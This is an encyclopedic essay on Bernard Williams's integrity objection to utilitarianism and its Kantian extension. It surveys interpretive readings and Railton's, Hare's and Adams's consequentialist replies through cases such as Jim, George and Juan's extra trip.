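# Consequentialist and Kantian replies to the integrity objection

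## Williams's charge and what it has been taken to mean

The integrity objection is an argument against utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. The British philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) put it forward in *Utilitarianism* (1973), a book that pairs his essay with a defence of the theory by the Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart. Williams argued that a person who really lived as a utilitarian would have to treat the things her life is built on, such as a marriage, a cause or a refusal to kill, as items in a sum, and give them up whenever doing so would produce more well-being. He called this an attack on her integrity. He used the word in its root sense of wholeness, which has little to do with honesty, to mean the unity between a person, the projects she identifies with and the actions that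 flow from them.

Williams and other philosophers later extended the objection to impartial morality in general, meaning any moral theory on which "it is mine" or "it is me" is not by itself a moral reason. Kantian ethics, which grounds duties in principles that any rational person could accept, is impartial in this sense, so Kantians as well as utilitarians have had to look for an answer. Their answers differ a good deal, partly because they disagree about what the objection is. Williams's essay is dense, and its most quoted page can be read in more than one way.

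### Consequentialism and negative responsibility

Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome overall, whatever makes outcomes good. Utilitarians measure outcomes by total well-being. Williams traced much of the trouble to consequentialism itself, so he took some care to define it, which is harder than it looks. Defining consequentialists as those who find ultimate value only in states of affairs would include Kant, since he could be said to value the state of affairs in which people act from duty. Utilitarians would be excluded if the definition were that consequentialists never value an action for its own sake, because people find happiness in doing things for their own sake and a utilitarian has to be able to count that.

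Williams's test for consequentialism is whether a person's having done the right thing implies that she brought about a better state of affairs than any other she could have. Non-consequentialists deny that it does. On their view, a man may believe that the world is better the more people keep their promises, discover that keeping his own will lead several others to break theirs, and still think he ought to keep it, since making sure that other people keep their promises need not be his business.

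Rejecting consequentialism in this sense is a modest step, since it does not commit anyone to absolute prohibitions. Williams thought it might be sensible to hold both that outcomes do not settle everything and that any kind of act could have consequences so awful that it would be right to do something else.

Williams derived what he called negative responsibility from the consequentialist's concern with states of affairs. On this doctrine, a person is just as responsible for what she fails to prevent as for what she does. The consequentialist cares about which states of affairs the world contains, so when a state of affairs will come about if I do this but not if I do that, it is a consequence of my choice and I have to weigh it. It makes no difference whether the causal chain runs through another person's decision, except where that makes the result itself better or worse, because all causal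 links count equally. "Responsible" here means only that the agent must take the outcome into account, not that she is to blame for it.

Williams thought this took an ordinary moral idea one step too far. Most people accept that it cannot matter in itself, morally, whether a harm falls on me or on a stranger. The consequentialist adds that it cannot matter in itself whether I or a stranger causes the harm. On this view, the agent is only "a locus of causal intervention in the world". Williams admitted that the idea has a certain high-minded appeal, but he considered its high-mindedness part of what is wrong with it.

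### George and Jim

Williams makes his argument with two stories. In the first, George has just taken a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job, and his poor health limits the jobs he can take. His wife has to work to support the family, they have small children, and the strain is doing damage, especially to the children. An older chemist says he can get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such warfare. The older man is not too keen on it himself, but he points out that the job and the laboratory will still exist if George refuses. The job will go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal. The older man confides that he is making the offer partly because this rival alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly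 wrong with the research.

Jim, on a botanical expedition in South America, wanders into the central square of a small town, where twenty Indians stand tied up against a wall with armed men in front of them. The captain explains that they are a random group of the inhabitants, and that his men are about to shoot them to discourage protest against the government. Since Jim is an honoured visitor, the captain offers him the privilege of killing one of them himself. If he accepts, the others go free. If he declines, a soldier called Pedro will go ahead and shoot all twenty. Jim wonders about seizing a gun, but any such attempt would plainly get him and all the captives killed. The men against the wall and the other villagers understand the situation and are begging him to accept.

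A utilitarian will conclude that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot, and will find both answers obvious unless the stories hide some special factor. Williams first objected to the claim that the answers are obvious. Many people would wonder whether the answer about George could be right at all, and someone who came to accept the answer about Jim might still find it far from obvious. Williams gave his own verdicts late and briefly. He thought the utilitarian wrong about George and "probably right" about Jim. He conceded that such examples are schematic, since they rule out other things the agent might do and ignore any moral considerations that might arise from how the agent got into the situation. He used them to bring out an idea for which a utilitarian has no use, that each person is responsible for his own actions in a special way in which he is not responsible for the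 actions of others.

### Why counting the agent's distress does not help

A utilitarian who dislikes these conclusions can look for further consequences. George would be wretched in that laboratory, and Jim might never recover from having shot a bound man. Counting their suffering might change the result.

Williams devoted a section of the essay to arguing that utilitarians cannot meet his objection by counting the agent's distress among the consequences. Suppose that Jim kills one man to save nineteen and feels terrible afterwards because he thinks he has done wrong. On the utilitarian account he has not done wrong, so his feeling rests on a mistake, and a utilitarian can hardly give it much weight without encouraging it. Even if Jim's distress counted fully, the nineteen lives would outweigh it.

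He then argued that a strict utilitarian should give such feelings no weight. In his example, a small racial minority does nobody any harm, but the majority are so prejudiced that merely knowing the minority is there makes them very uncomfortable. Any programme to change their minds would be slow and ineffective. If every discomfort counts, the calculation may well favour removing the minority. To avoid that, the utilitarian will want to exclude all pains caused only by views that are irrational by utilitarian standards. But this would also exclude George's and Jim's feelings. If shooting was the right choice before anyone counted Jim's distress, then his distress comes from a view that is irrational by utilitarian standards and should not be counted.

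This last step is weaker than the rest. Classical utilitarians hold that pain counts whatever its source, as Williams knew, so they can include George's misery in the calculation and look for other reasons to protect the minority. Including such feelings doesn't change the verdict on Jim, given the number of lives at stake, but it could change the verdict on George. Williams allowed that George's feelings are a larger share of what is at stake, and years of misery in a household already under strain might conceivably outweigh a salary and a somewhat slower weapons programme.

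Utilitarians also appeal to the example an act sets. Williams replied that if an act is the best one in its circumstances, people who copy it in similar circumstances will also be doing what is best. It can set a bad precedent only for people who mistake different circumstances for similar ones. Such confusion is fairly common, and a realistic utilitarian will allow for it, but it is hard to see whom Jim would confuse, or how George's private decision would influence anyone whose mind was not already made up.

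Williams's main point does not depend on any of these quantities. Critics may call Jim's reluctance self-indulgent squeamishness, and Williams agreed that the accusation can be unnerving. But it invites Jim to regard his feelings as unpleasant experiences, like seasickness, when to Jim they express his thought that shooting this man would be wrong. He has to work out whether that thought is right, and he cannot do so by treating the feeling as a discomfort. A person who comes to regard her moral feelings as things that merely happen to her has lost her sense of who she is morally. For Williams that is already a loss of integrity, so a utilitarian who offers to add Jim's distress to the sum is again treating his moral feelings as mere discomfort.

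### The agent as a channel

If Jim refuses, twenty people will die, and their relatives will tell him, truthfully, that he could have prevented it. Williams accepted that this may be enough to call Jim responsible in some sense, but he denied that Jim would have made the deaths happen, because Jim's refusal does not make Pedro shoot. A captain who said "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying. Describing the killings as Jim's effect on the world through Pedro ignores Pedro's own intentions and projects. Williams preferred to ask how Pedro's projects affect Jim's decision.

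Williams set aside two better-known complaints. He thought the distinction between doing harm and allowing it was important, but too unclear to rely on in very hard cases. He agreed that utilitarians need to say where the duty to improve the world stops, but thought the question irrelevant to Jim's case, since nobody thinks Jim could decently say it was none of his business.

Williams's own argument relies on the notion of a project. He never defined it, but his examples range from wanting food for one's family, through tastes and intellectual pursuits, to support for a political cause and a settled hatred of cruelty. A utilitarian also has a project, that of bringing about the best outcomes, but it depends on people having other projects, because the best outcomes consist in good part of people realizing theirs.

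A utilitarian should not exclude a project such as a hatred of injustice on the ground that it already concerns other people's interests. By that criterion she would have to exclude every desire that is not plainly selfish, leaving only appetite and the benevolent management of happiness as human motives. She does better to admit that people find happiness in being involved in things other than happiness. Williams called the deepest of these involvements commitments, and said their objects could include people, causes, institutions, careers, one's own genius and the pursuit of danger. A commitment is a project so deep in a person's life that it partly defines who they are. The utilitarian may even find that committed people are happier than others and less prone to breakdown or suicide, which would give her good reason to welcome commitments.

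Up to this point, Williams has argued from premises a utilitarian can share. He parts from the utilitarian when he considers someone who is both a utilitarian and committed to projects of her own. As a utilitarian, she considers all the satisfactions she can affect from where she happens to be and does whatever will produce the most. Her own commitments count only as some satisfactions among the rest. Other people's projects shape her decision to an indefinite extent, because she should assist the harmless ones and frustrate the harmful ones. Pedro's part in the affair therefore determines what Jim must do as much as the captives' wish to live does. If the total goes against her commitment, the utilitarian will reply that the calculation already included it and that it was outweighed.

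Williams thought it reasonable to expect a man to give up a taste or a passing wish when the utilitarian sum requires it, but not a commitment around which he has built his life. Utilitarianism would have him regard even that commitment as one dispensable satisfaction among others, just because other people's projects have made the sum come out that way. Williams argued that this demand turns him into a channel between everyone's projects, including his own, and the best available decision. His actions no longer flow from his convictions. The demand alienates him from both, and is therefore, "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

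In 2023 the philosopher Nikhil Venkatesh pointed out a gap in this passage. Williams treats the agent's own project and the utilitarian recommendation as if they could never coincide, but someone might make the general good her own deepest project, a possibility Williams himself had raised a few pages earlier. When she follows the utilitarian calculation, she acts from her own conviction, without being alienated from anything. That seems right, and it means that Williams's target must be the attempt to combine utilitarianism with other commitments. Since almost everyone has other commitments, the narrower objection still applies widely.

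Williams acknowledged that none of this tells Jim what to do. He wanted Jim to start from the difference between killing someone himself and Pedro's killing someone because of what Jim does, and then to ask why that difference seems to matter less in his case than in George's. Williams suggested that perhaps much of our objection to killing people is an objection to their being killed, and that it may matter that the people at risk are there in front of Jim. In any case, he thought Jim should first try to understand his deepest reactions, rather than discount them or simply add them to the calculation.

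### What exactly is the charge?

R. M. Hare, a leading utilitarian of the period who had been Williams's tutor at Oxford, took the cases of George and Jim as counterexamples to utilitarianism. On that reading, Williams argues that utilitarianism is false because it requires George and Jim to do things that are wrong. A utilitarian can reply by defending those requirements or by explaining why our intuitions about such outlandish cases are unreliable.

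Williams rejected this reading before and after Hare proposed it. In 1973 he wrote that the question was less whether the reader agreed with the utilitarian's answer than whether she accepted the utilitarian's way of looking at the matter. In a 1995 reply, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he wrote that if the two stories have a resonance, "it is not the sound of a principle being dented by an ...". He also thought utilitarians were probably right about Jim, so he is unlikely to have meant that case as a counterexample. George's case supports Hare's reading a little more, because Williams did think the utilitarian answer was wrong there. But he reached that verdict through the argument about projects, so it cannot also be the evidence for that argument.

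The same encyclopedia entry warns against a second mistake, reading Williams as praising integrity as a virtue whose value utilitarians left out of their calculations. If that had been his complaint, utilitarians could have added the value and kept their theory.

Many readers have instead taken the objection to be that utilitarians ask too much. On this reading, people should not have to give up what makes their lives worth living whenever doing so would increase the total good. Elizabeth Ashford understood the objection this way in a 2000 article, and replied that any plausible morality will require people to set their commitments aside in emergencies. The text gives this reading some support, since Williams wrote of an unlimited responsibility to act for the best. The reading also appeared in reference works for a long time. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's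 *Bernard Williams* has Williams tracing "implausible demandingness" to negative responsibility, where the current version has "fundamental absurdity".

The change is an improvement. Williams had expressly set aside the question of limits as irrelevant to Jim, and George's case makes the difficulty plainer, because the utilitarian asks him only to accept a decent salary and relieve his family. If something is wrong with that request, it can only be that George would have to act against his own conviction, since the request doesn't demand too much of him in any ordinary sense. The objection then depends entirely on the relation between a person and her convictions.

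In *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Samuel Scheffler (1982) tried to say more exactly what in utilitarianism threatens integrity. Williams had complained that a utilitarian must regard her projects as dispensable. Scheffler observed that if dispensability alone were the fault, nearly every moral theory short of complete egoism would share it. Virtually everyone agrees that a person must drop what she is doing and help if things get bad enough, though theories differ over how bad they must get.

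He therefore located the fault in a mismatch between people's concerns and what utilitarianism requires of them. People acquire their concerns from their own point of view, and care about them independently of their weight in an impartial ranking of outcomes, and usually out of proportion to it. Utilitarianism requires them to give time and energy to the people and projects they care about in strict proportion to the impersonal value of doing so. On this view, a woman who spends her evenings rehearsing with a choir may continue only as long as no other use of the evenings would do more good. The requirement applies at all times, not only in emergencies, and even when it happens to favour the choir.

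Scheffler's version has clear advantages. It does not count against moral theories that sometimes require sacrifice but do not always demand proportion, and it applies to every consequentialist theory, not just utilitarianism, because they all require the best available outcome. It also suggests a solution, which is to let people give their projects more than their impersonal weight. But it ignores Pedro's role. As Scheffler acknowledged, his reading makes no distinction between a soldier and a flood threatening the twenty, whereas Williams strongly emphasized the difference between my projects and somebody else's. A reply that answers Scheffler's version may therefore not address what Jim is responsible for.

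Venkatesh moved the charge from what utilitarians require people to do to what they must be like inside. His version is a short argument:

1. Nobody can hold a project as a commitment while regarding it impartially or as dispensable.
2. Anyone who accepts utilitarianism regards all her projects impartially and as dispensable.
3. So nobody who accepts utilitarianism can have commitments.

To regard a project impartially is to give it no extra value for being one's own. A committed person does not treat her project as dispensable, but this cannot mean that she would hold on to it whatever happened. If Satan threatened humanity with untold suffering unless she gave it up, refusing would make her a dangerous fanatic. Venkatesh drew on Williams's remarks about the unthinkable, according to which some courses of action may not occur to a person as options. She can describe them, but even weighing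 them against the alternatives strikes her as dishonourable. A commitment makes some actions unthinkable in this way. Extreme circumstances may force her to consider them, and she must then deliberate, in an unfamiliar and disturbing way, about things that are usually fixed points in her deliberation. For the utilitarian, no action is unthinkable. Williams remarked that she will have something to say even about the difference between massacring seven million people and massacring seven million and one.

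There are three ways to reply to this argument. The first is to deny the first premise and hold that a commitment can be real even if its holder knows under what conditions she would give it up. The second is to deny the second premise and hold that a person can accept utilitarianism as the standard that makes acts right without thinking in its terms. The third is to accept the conclusion. Venkatesh leaned towards this third reply, on which utilitarians should admit that their outlook leaves no room for commitment and argue that people would be right to do without commitment.

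Venkatesh also rejected the further argument that utilitarianism is incoherent because, if committed people are happier, a utilitarian must want people to have commitments that her theory forbids them. He replied that a utilitarian aims at everyone's well-being, which may not be served by securing her own, and that it may be best for one person to do something that would be bad if everybody did it. He borrowed a case from the philosopher Fred Feldman, in which a child falls through thin ice in the middle of a pond with adults all round the edge. If two of them go out, everyone will fall in, but an adult who knows that the others will stay put should go. Similarly, it might be best for one person to live without commitments in a world where most people keep theirs.

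The most recent reading, in Marshall's master's thesis *The Meaning of Integrity* (McMaster University, 2025), returns to reasons. Marshall argues that Williams was describing how agents work, not complaining that too much is asked of them. He takes a commitment to be a person's judgement about what matters ethically, which gives her a real reason to act. Other considerations may outweigh that reason but cannot remove it. His example is a vegetarian who opens a menu and sees that two favourite dishes, a schnitzel and a carbonara, both contain pork. If concern for animals is a commitment of hers, the tastiness of the schnitzel may not figure in her decision at all. A diner who orders it on the grounds that he has already been vegetarian all day never had the commitment. Marshall faults impartial theories for allowing only the reasons that show up from the impartial standpoint. Jim's choice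 is hard because he has reasons on both sides, and a theory that makes it easy misdescribes his situation.

Marshall uses this against Scheffler. Suppose a man can save either his wife or a stranger, and the impartial theory also favours saving his wife, for impartial reasons. He sacrifices nothing by complying, but if the theorist recognizes only the impartial reason, she ignores his own. Permission to favour his own projects would not fix this, since the theory already permits him to save his wife.

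Marshall's account explains better than its rivals why Williams could agree with the utilitarian about Jim and still object. It fits Williams's list of commitments less well. It covers George's opposition to chemical weapons, which is an ethical judgement. But the list also includes the artist's own genius and the mountaineer's pursuit of danger, and the account leaves these out because they are odd examples of judgements about right and wrong.

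The encyclopedia entry makes a bolder claim than any of these. According to the entry, there is no such thing as impartial agency, and if everyone permanently took up the utilitarian standpoint, there would be no separate agents left, only one great collective agent, like a swarm of bees. The argument does not support so strong a claim. Venkatesh's sincere utilitarian, whose one deep project is the general good, has an odd and perhaps impoverished life, but she still makes decisions and acts on her beliefs.

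### From utilitarianism to Kant

Williams's 1973 essay is about utilitarianism, but he had described negative responsibility as impartiality taken to an extreme, and Kantians also value impartiality. Within a few years he was criticizing utilitarianism and Kantianism together. In an essay collected in 1981, he wrote that Kantian moral thought abstracts from the identity of persons, and utilitarian thought from their separateness. His complaint against Kantians concerns the standpoint from which they think a moral agent must be moved. On this picture, if I help my sister from a properly moral motive, the principle I act on does not mention that she is my sister. A course handout, *Critique of deontology and utilitarianism* (2023), notes that Williams did not accuse Kantians of banning personal ties, since impartial principles can make room for them. He objected to the idea that someone acting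 out of love needs such a principle at all, which is the point of his case of the man who can save only one of two people, one of them his wife.

The same essay introduced the term "ground project". *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* describes a ground project as one that is closely bound up with a person's existence, gives her life meaning and carries her forward. It need not be selfish, and may even require self-sacrifice. It may also conflict radically with morality, and when it does, an impartial moralist of either school will expect her to put morality first. Williams doubted that this must always be reasonable, because she would be giving up what makes her interested in going on living at all.

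Williams made his fullest argument against the Kantian in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Thomas, in *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams*, presents it as a reply to roughly the following Kantian argument. A rational agent acts on reasons, which requires her to be able to stand back from her desires and see herself as one agent among others. From that position her own desires have no special standing, so she has to decide as if she were making laws for everyone.

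Williams accepted that I can stand back from my desires and reflect on them, but denied that this commits me to bringing my decisions into harmony with everyone else's. When I ask what is true about the world, other people's findings bear on mine because we are all investigating the same world. But when I ask what to do, the action I settle on will be mine, and I will be the cause of whatever changes it brings about. If a person did strip away all her particular desires and concerns to decide as a pure lawmaker, Williams asked, "does it leave anyone in particular for me to be?" On Thomas's account, he was also unimpressed by the offer to put back a permission to live one's own life, because he thought that needing such a permission showed the inquiry had already gone wrong.

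The charge has less force against a Kantian, though. Kantians do not add up satisfactions, so they do not turn anyone into a channel for the projects of others. They also do not accept the strong form of negative responsibility, so a Kantian can tell Jim that Pedro is responsible for the killings Pedro commits. Scheffler's version does not apply to Kantians, because they do not require strict proportion. Marshall's does, and he names duty-based systems alongside consequentialist ones as examples of what Williams opposed. Venkatesh directed his argument only at utilitarians, and only half of it carries over. A Kantian need not see her marriage or her cause as one among everybody's, but she does have to regard it as something she would give up if duty forbade it. Kantians and consequentialists therefore both face the question of whether a person can hold a commitment on those terms.

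## Railton: an impartial standard without impartial deliberation

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), the American philosopher Peter Railton argued that a consequentialist can hold a commitment on those terms, as long as she distinguishes what makes an act right from how she should think when she chooses. Philosophers call the first a criterion of rightness and the second a decision procedure. Similarly, a surgeon's operation succeeds if the patient recovers, but she should concentrate on the artery while she operates.

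Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, had already written that the end supplying the criterion of rightness need not be the one people consciously aim at. Railton went further by describing a person whose criterion of rightness is separate from his conscious aims, and by asking whether he can still love his wife.

### John and Anne

John seems a model husband. He notices what his wife Anne needs and goes out of his way to provide it. When a friend remarks on this, John explains that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to do so, that he knows Anne better than anyone else, and that his affection for her makes it no great burden. He adds that life would be awful if people didn't take special care of the ones they love.

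John is sincere, but Anne might be hurt to overhear him, since she might have hoped that he looked after her at least partly for her own sake. In his explanation, the fact that it is Anne counts as a reason only once he has turned it into one that would hold for anybody. He mentions even his affection only as a convenient fact that makes helping her less of a burden. Railton called this alienation, meaning roughly an estrangement that involves some loss, whether or not anyone notices the loss.

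Railton compared John with a woman called Helen, who has supported her friend Lisa through a long depression. When Lisa tries to thank her, Helen replies that Lisa deserved it, that they had agreed to stick together, and that she will probably ask the same of Lisa one day. Helen reasons about duty and reciprocity where John reasons about consequences, and Lisa may find the answer just as chilling. Railton therefore did not think the problem was unique to consequentialists. He also did not think a consequentialist could solve it by adding unalienated relationships to her list of good things, because the problem comes from the way a moral theory asks people to look at their lives.

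Railton did not regard all alienation as bad. An overprotective husband or a parent who favours one child needs some distance from his own feelings. People often form what Williams called ground projects when they are young, in a particular family or class, and someone who never examines them loses some of her autonomy.

### The hedonist and the tennis player

Railton approached John's problem through a simpler one. A hedonist, in this sense, wants only his own greatest happiness. He notices that people who think less about their own happiness, and care about friends and causes for their own sake, are happier than he is. Philosophers call this the paradox of hedonism. Railton thought it was a practical difficulty, not a contradiction, because "hedonism" can mean two different views. Subjective hedonism is the view that one should, whenever possible, try to work out which act will bring one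 the most happiness, and do it. Objective hedonism is the view that one should do whatever will in fact bring one the most happiness, even if this means not thinking about happiness at all.

A sophisticated hedonist aims at the happiest life open to him without committing himself to thinking in terms of happiness. If he notices that happy people tend to be loyal friends, he has to find out how to become one, because merely seeming loyal isn't what makes those people happy.

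Railton argues that someone can acquire a sincere attachment for an ulterior reason, and gives the example of a competitive tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his play. A professional tells him to think less about results and devote himself to the game. With effort, he comes to enjoy the game for its own sake, and he plays better. He would have given up the new approach if his play had not improved, but he does not deceive himself about wanting to win, and has no need to. His motives meet what Railton called a counterfactual condition, because he does things for their own sake but would not go on as he does if it were incompatible with his larger aim.

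Someone may object that if I would drop a friend under certain conditions, I don't value him for himself. Railton replied that this confuses the structure of a commitment with its strength. Being committed to someone for her own sake partly means having reasons to act that don't derive from any other concern. Other reasons can still outweigh them. If nothing could, nobody could be committed both to a spouse and to a child, since at most one of them could come first when their needs conflict. Railton wrote that "contingency is not expendability". Ordinary friendships also lapse when people change or move away, and we don't conclude that they were never real.

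Railton was less sure about the hedonist than about the tennis player. In a footnote he allowed that it probably matters what a commitment depends on, and he left open whether attachments that depend on one's own happiness can belong to the happiest lives. The happiest people might be those who would reject any form of hedonism. If so, a sophisticated hedonist would have reason to stop being a hedonist, and objective hedonism could still be the correct standard even though he no longer believed it.

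### Juan and Linda

The same distinction applies to morality when the agent's own happiness is replaced by the best outcome for everyone. Subjective consequentialism is the view that whenever one faces a choice, one should try to determine which available act would most promote the good, and then try to do it. Objective consequentialism is the view that an act is right if it would in fact promote the good more than any other act available to the agent. An act is available if the agent would succeed in doing it if he tried. Railton proposed a weighted list of goods, including happiness, knowledge, autonomy, solidarity and beauty, in place of the classical utilitarian's single measure.

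A sophisticated consequentialist has a standing commitment to leading the life with the best outcomes, but no special commitment to any way of making decisions. He often has good reason not to calculate. Some emergencies leave no time for it, and many choices, such as which shoelace to tie first, don't merit it. Anyone who had to work out how long to deliberate before deliberating would also have to work out how long to spend on that, and so on without end. A timid employee who ponders whether to ask for a rise will talk himself out of it. John also has reason to calculate less, since his readiness to look at everything in terms of consequences keeps things out of his marriage that he himself would recognize as important.

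Railton's contrasting husband is Juan. When asked about his devotion to his wife Linda, Juan says that he loves her, that he even likes her, and that after all they have been through it is almost a part of him to do things for her. When his friend presses him about the needier people he could be helping, Juan answers that the world is better when people can have a relationship like theirs, and that nobody could have one if everyone were always asking who had the greatest need. He knows that he can't always put family first. But he thinks that people who try to save the world by themselves burn out or lose touch, and that those who keep at it usually have a life that doesn't make them miserable.

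Juan meets the counterfactual condition in its moral form. He ordinarily acts for Linda's sake rather than to do what is right, but he would seek a different sort of life if he did not think his own morally defensible. The condition applies to his way of life, so he need not think about it before each kindness. We can see that he meets it when a friend challenges him, and we would also see it if his circumstances changed.

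Railton conceded that this involves some alienation from Linda. He doubted that it took anything of value from the marriage, or that Linda would mind hearing what Juan said. He pointed out that the condition comes from Juan's moral character, which is the sort of thing people consider when they commit to each other. He also thought that a man who refuses to hear such questions cuts himself off from everyone outside his own circle.

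Venkatesh points out in *Utilitarianism and the Social Nature of Persons* that part of Juan's answer to his friend is weak. Things would go badly if everyone gave up close relationships, but that does not show that Juan should keep his, because most people will keep theirs whatever he does, just as the other adults around Feldman's pond will stay where they are. A consequentialist has to ask what will happen if Juan lives differently while others live as they do now. Juan's remarks about burning out do bear on that question, and Railton's defence of him has to rest on them.

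Juan's reasons also raise a worry. *The Alienation Objection*, an article on the website utilitarianism.net, distinguishes Railton's proposal from advice to use rules of thumb. Someone who adopts a rule of thumb changes her strategy but not her goals, while a sophisticated consequentialist acquires new goals. The considerations that move him are then no longer those that, on his own theory, justify what he does, a split for which Michael Stocker coined the phrase "moral schizophrenia". If I visit a friend in hospital because I care about him, my motive seems fitting, and it is odd for a theory to approve of it only because it is useful. Railton's list of goods eases this somewhat, since he held that a friendship is itself valuable, and not a means to some abstract value called friendship. Still, Juan gives his marriage to Linda more weight than anybody else's, though his theory counts them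 equally.

### The extra trip

Railton then considers a case in which Juan's love and his theory conflict. Juan and Linda have a commuting marriage and normally meet every other week. One week she seems depressed and harried, and he decides to make an extra trip to be with her. If he stayed at home, he could send the fare to Oxfam, which would use it to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Suppose that the donation would do more good, even after counting Linda's low spirits, Juan's guilt and any harm to the marriage. Suppose also that Juan knows this and could make the donation if he tried, but that, given his character, he will not try.

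Railton claimed that Juan acts wrongly, but that he may still be someone who should have the character that leads him to do so, because any other character open to him would make his life as a whole go worse by the same standard.

An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose each extra trip produces 10 units of good and each cheque 40, and Juan faces the choice twenty times in his life. He can be devoted to Linda, or detached enough to write the cheque whenever it does more good. A detached Juan has a worse marriage. He also becomes more cynical, as Railton suggests, and does less for other people over the years.

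| Invented units of good | Devoted Juan | Detached Juan | Devoted Juan, if he wrote the cheques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty trips or cheques | 200 | 800 | 800 |
| The rest of the marriage | 1,500 | 700 | 1,500 |
| The rest of his help to others | 3,000 | 2,200 | 3,000 |
| Lifetime total | 4,700 | 3,700 | 5,300 |

Each trip falls 30 units short of the best available act, so each trip is wrong, and together they fall 600 units short. The devoted character is still 1,000 units better than the detached one. The outcome in the last column would be better than either, but no character open to Juan leads to it, because a man who could coolly write the cheque every time would have to be less devoted to Linda. On any particular day, however, Juan would succeed in writing it if he tried, and staying at home once would not alter his character. Railton therefore could not excuse the trip on the ground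 that Juan had no alternative. In a footnote he allowed for rare cases in which a single exception to a valuable disposition would destroy it. The loss might then count against the exceptional act, which might not be right.

The result depends heavily on the figures. If each cheque did 90 units of good instead of 40, the two characters would tie at 4,700, and above that Juan ought to become detached. The same happens if detachment does less damage to his giving. Railton wrote only that things "may be" as he described, and said that which ways of deciding people should use is an empirical question, and not an easy one. A defender of Juan has to believe that love for one's family generally leads people to help strangers enough to make up for what strangers lose by it. That is plausible for many people but hardly certain for someone who could do a great deal of good with his money.

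Calling the trip wrong is less harsh than it sounds, because for Railton it means only that a better act was available, and whether to blame Juan is a separate question. He suspected that when we feel Juan is right to go, we are partly reacting to the kind of man who would stay at home and write a cheque while his wife was miserable. An objective consequentialist can share that reaction. Railton also thought this gave people's special concern for their own lives a firm place in moral practice, without the basic permission to favour one's own projects that Scheffler had proposed.

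The trip is somewhat hard to reconcile with the counterfactual condition, because Juan knowingly does less good than he could, so this act is not part of the life with the best outcomes. If the condition applies to his life as a whole, he still meets it, because he would change his life if he thought another one open to him was better. Railton accepted that nobody meets the condition strictly, and that even a committed sophisticated consequentialist can only try to meet it.

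### Hare's levels and Adams's motives

Other utilitarians also wanted people to be guided by more than calculation, but they applied the utilitarian test at a different point. In *Moral Thinking*, Hare (1981) distinguished two levels. At the critical level, a person reasons as a utilitarian, with impartial sympathy for everyone affected, and so arrives at moral principles. At the intuitive level, she applies those principles in daily life without working them out again. Ordinary people do some of both, unlike Hare's imagined archangel, who reasons so well that he needs only critical thinking, and his "prole", who can manage only the intuitive kind.

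Hare used the distinction to explain why duties seem to conflict. His example in the Tanner Lectures on Human Values is a man who ought to take his children on a picnic and also ought to show a friend round the Oxford colleges, and cannot do both. The principles behind both duties are good ones to have. When they conflict, he needs critical thinking to work out what he ought to do all things considered.

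On Hare's account, Juan would have absorbed a principle about husbands and wives that critical thinking recommends, and on an ordinary day he would visit Linda believing that he ought to. Railton's Juan needs no such principle. He goes because it is Linda, and when he makes the extra trip he knows it is not the best thing he could do.

*Motive Utilitarianism* (Robert Adams, 1976) is closer to Railton's view. Adams applied the test of utility to motives, so that one pattern of motivation is morally better than another to the extent that it is more useful. His example is Jack, an art lover who is so absorbed on his first visit to Chartres cathedral that he stays all day instead of the morning he had planned. He will miss his dinner, drive for hours in the dark, which he hates, and have trouble finding a bed. He even lingers over the carvings on the choir screen, which he enjoys less than the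 rest and will soon forget. That part of the visit is wrong by act-utilitarian standards, and he half knows it. But if he had cared more about making the best use of his time and less about seeing everything, he would have enjoyed the whole cathedral less. So Jack has the right motives even though they lead him to do some things that are wrong.

An act utilitarian may reply that Jack's lingering is part of a larger right act, making himself less calculating. Adams imagined that Jack had once taken "capriciousness training" to do this, and contrasted him with someone who jumps from a burning building. Once she has jumped, she has no further choice about hitting the ground, so nobody asks whether she was right to hit it. Jack can still walk away from the choir screen if he wants to, so his staying is a new choice, and one can ask whether it is right. The same is true of Juan's trip.

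Adams then considered what he called conscience utilitarianism, the view that we have a duty to do an act if and only if the most useful kind of conscience we could have would demand it. On this view, if that conscience would demand that Juan visit Linda, his trip is right even if another act would have better results. Railton rejected this view because the most useful conscience may sometimes demand an act with worse results than another, and he held that such an act is wrong. For a similar reason he rejected rule consequentialism, on which an act is right if it conforms to the rules whose general acceptance would be best. Following those rules could be disastrous if other people did not accept them.

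Railton's refusal keeps his theory simple, but it leaves him open to a doubt that Adams had already raised, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Adams' Critique of Global Consequentialism* (2020). Adams thought that in anything we would call a morality, the right sort of conscience has to stand in a certain relation to right acts, and that the most useful conscience may not stand in that relation to the most useful acts. When Railton added up the bad effects of Juan's staying at home, he included Juan's guilt. So the conscience that Juan ought to have would make him feel guilty for doing the right thing and leave him untroubled about doing the wrong one.

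*Does 'Ought' Imply 'Might'?* (2018) presents Adams's puzzle as a charge that the utilitarian position is incoherent. That seems too strong, since a utilitarian can judge a character and an act differently without contradiction, just as a good training programme can include some bad sessions. The drawback is that "wrong", as Railton used it, no longer picks out what a well-made conscience would warn a person against, and so loses much of what people ordinarily mean by the word.

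### Does the theory vanish?

The less Juan thinks about the consequentialist standard, the more he is open to an objection that Williams made to Smart in their 1973 book. Smart had said that utilitarianism is about the justification of acts and need not supply their motive, and he welcomed some spontaneity. Williams replied that act utilitarianism is distinctive for its account of which acts are right, and that a utilitarian's only interest in that question is in deciding what to do. He concluded that act utilitarianism has to be, within fairly narrow limits, a view about how to decide. On his account, an act utilitarian can use rules of thumb to save time but must watch for exceptions, and the more he cultivates spontaneity, the more exceptions he will miss.

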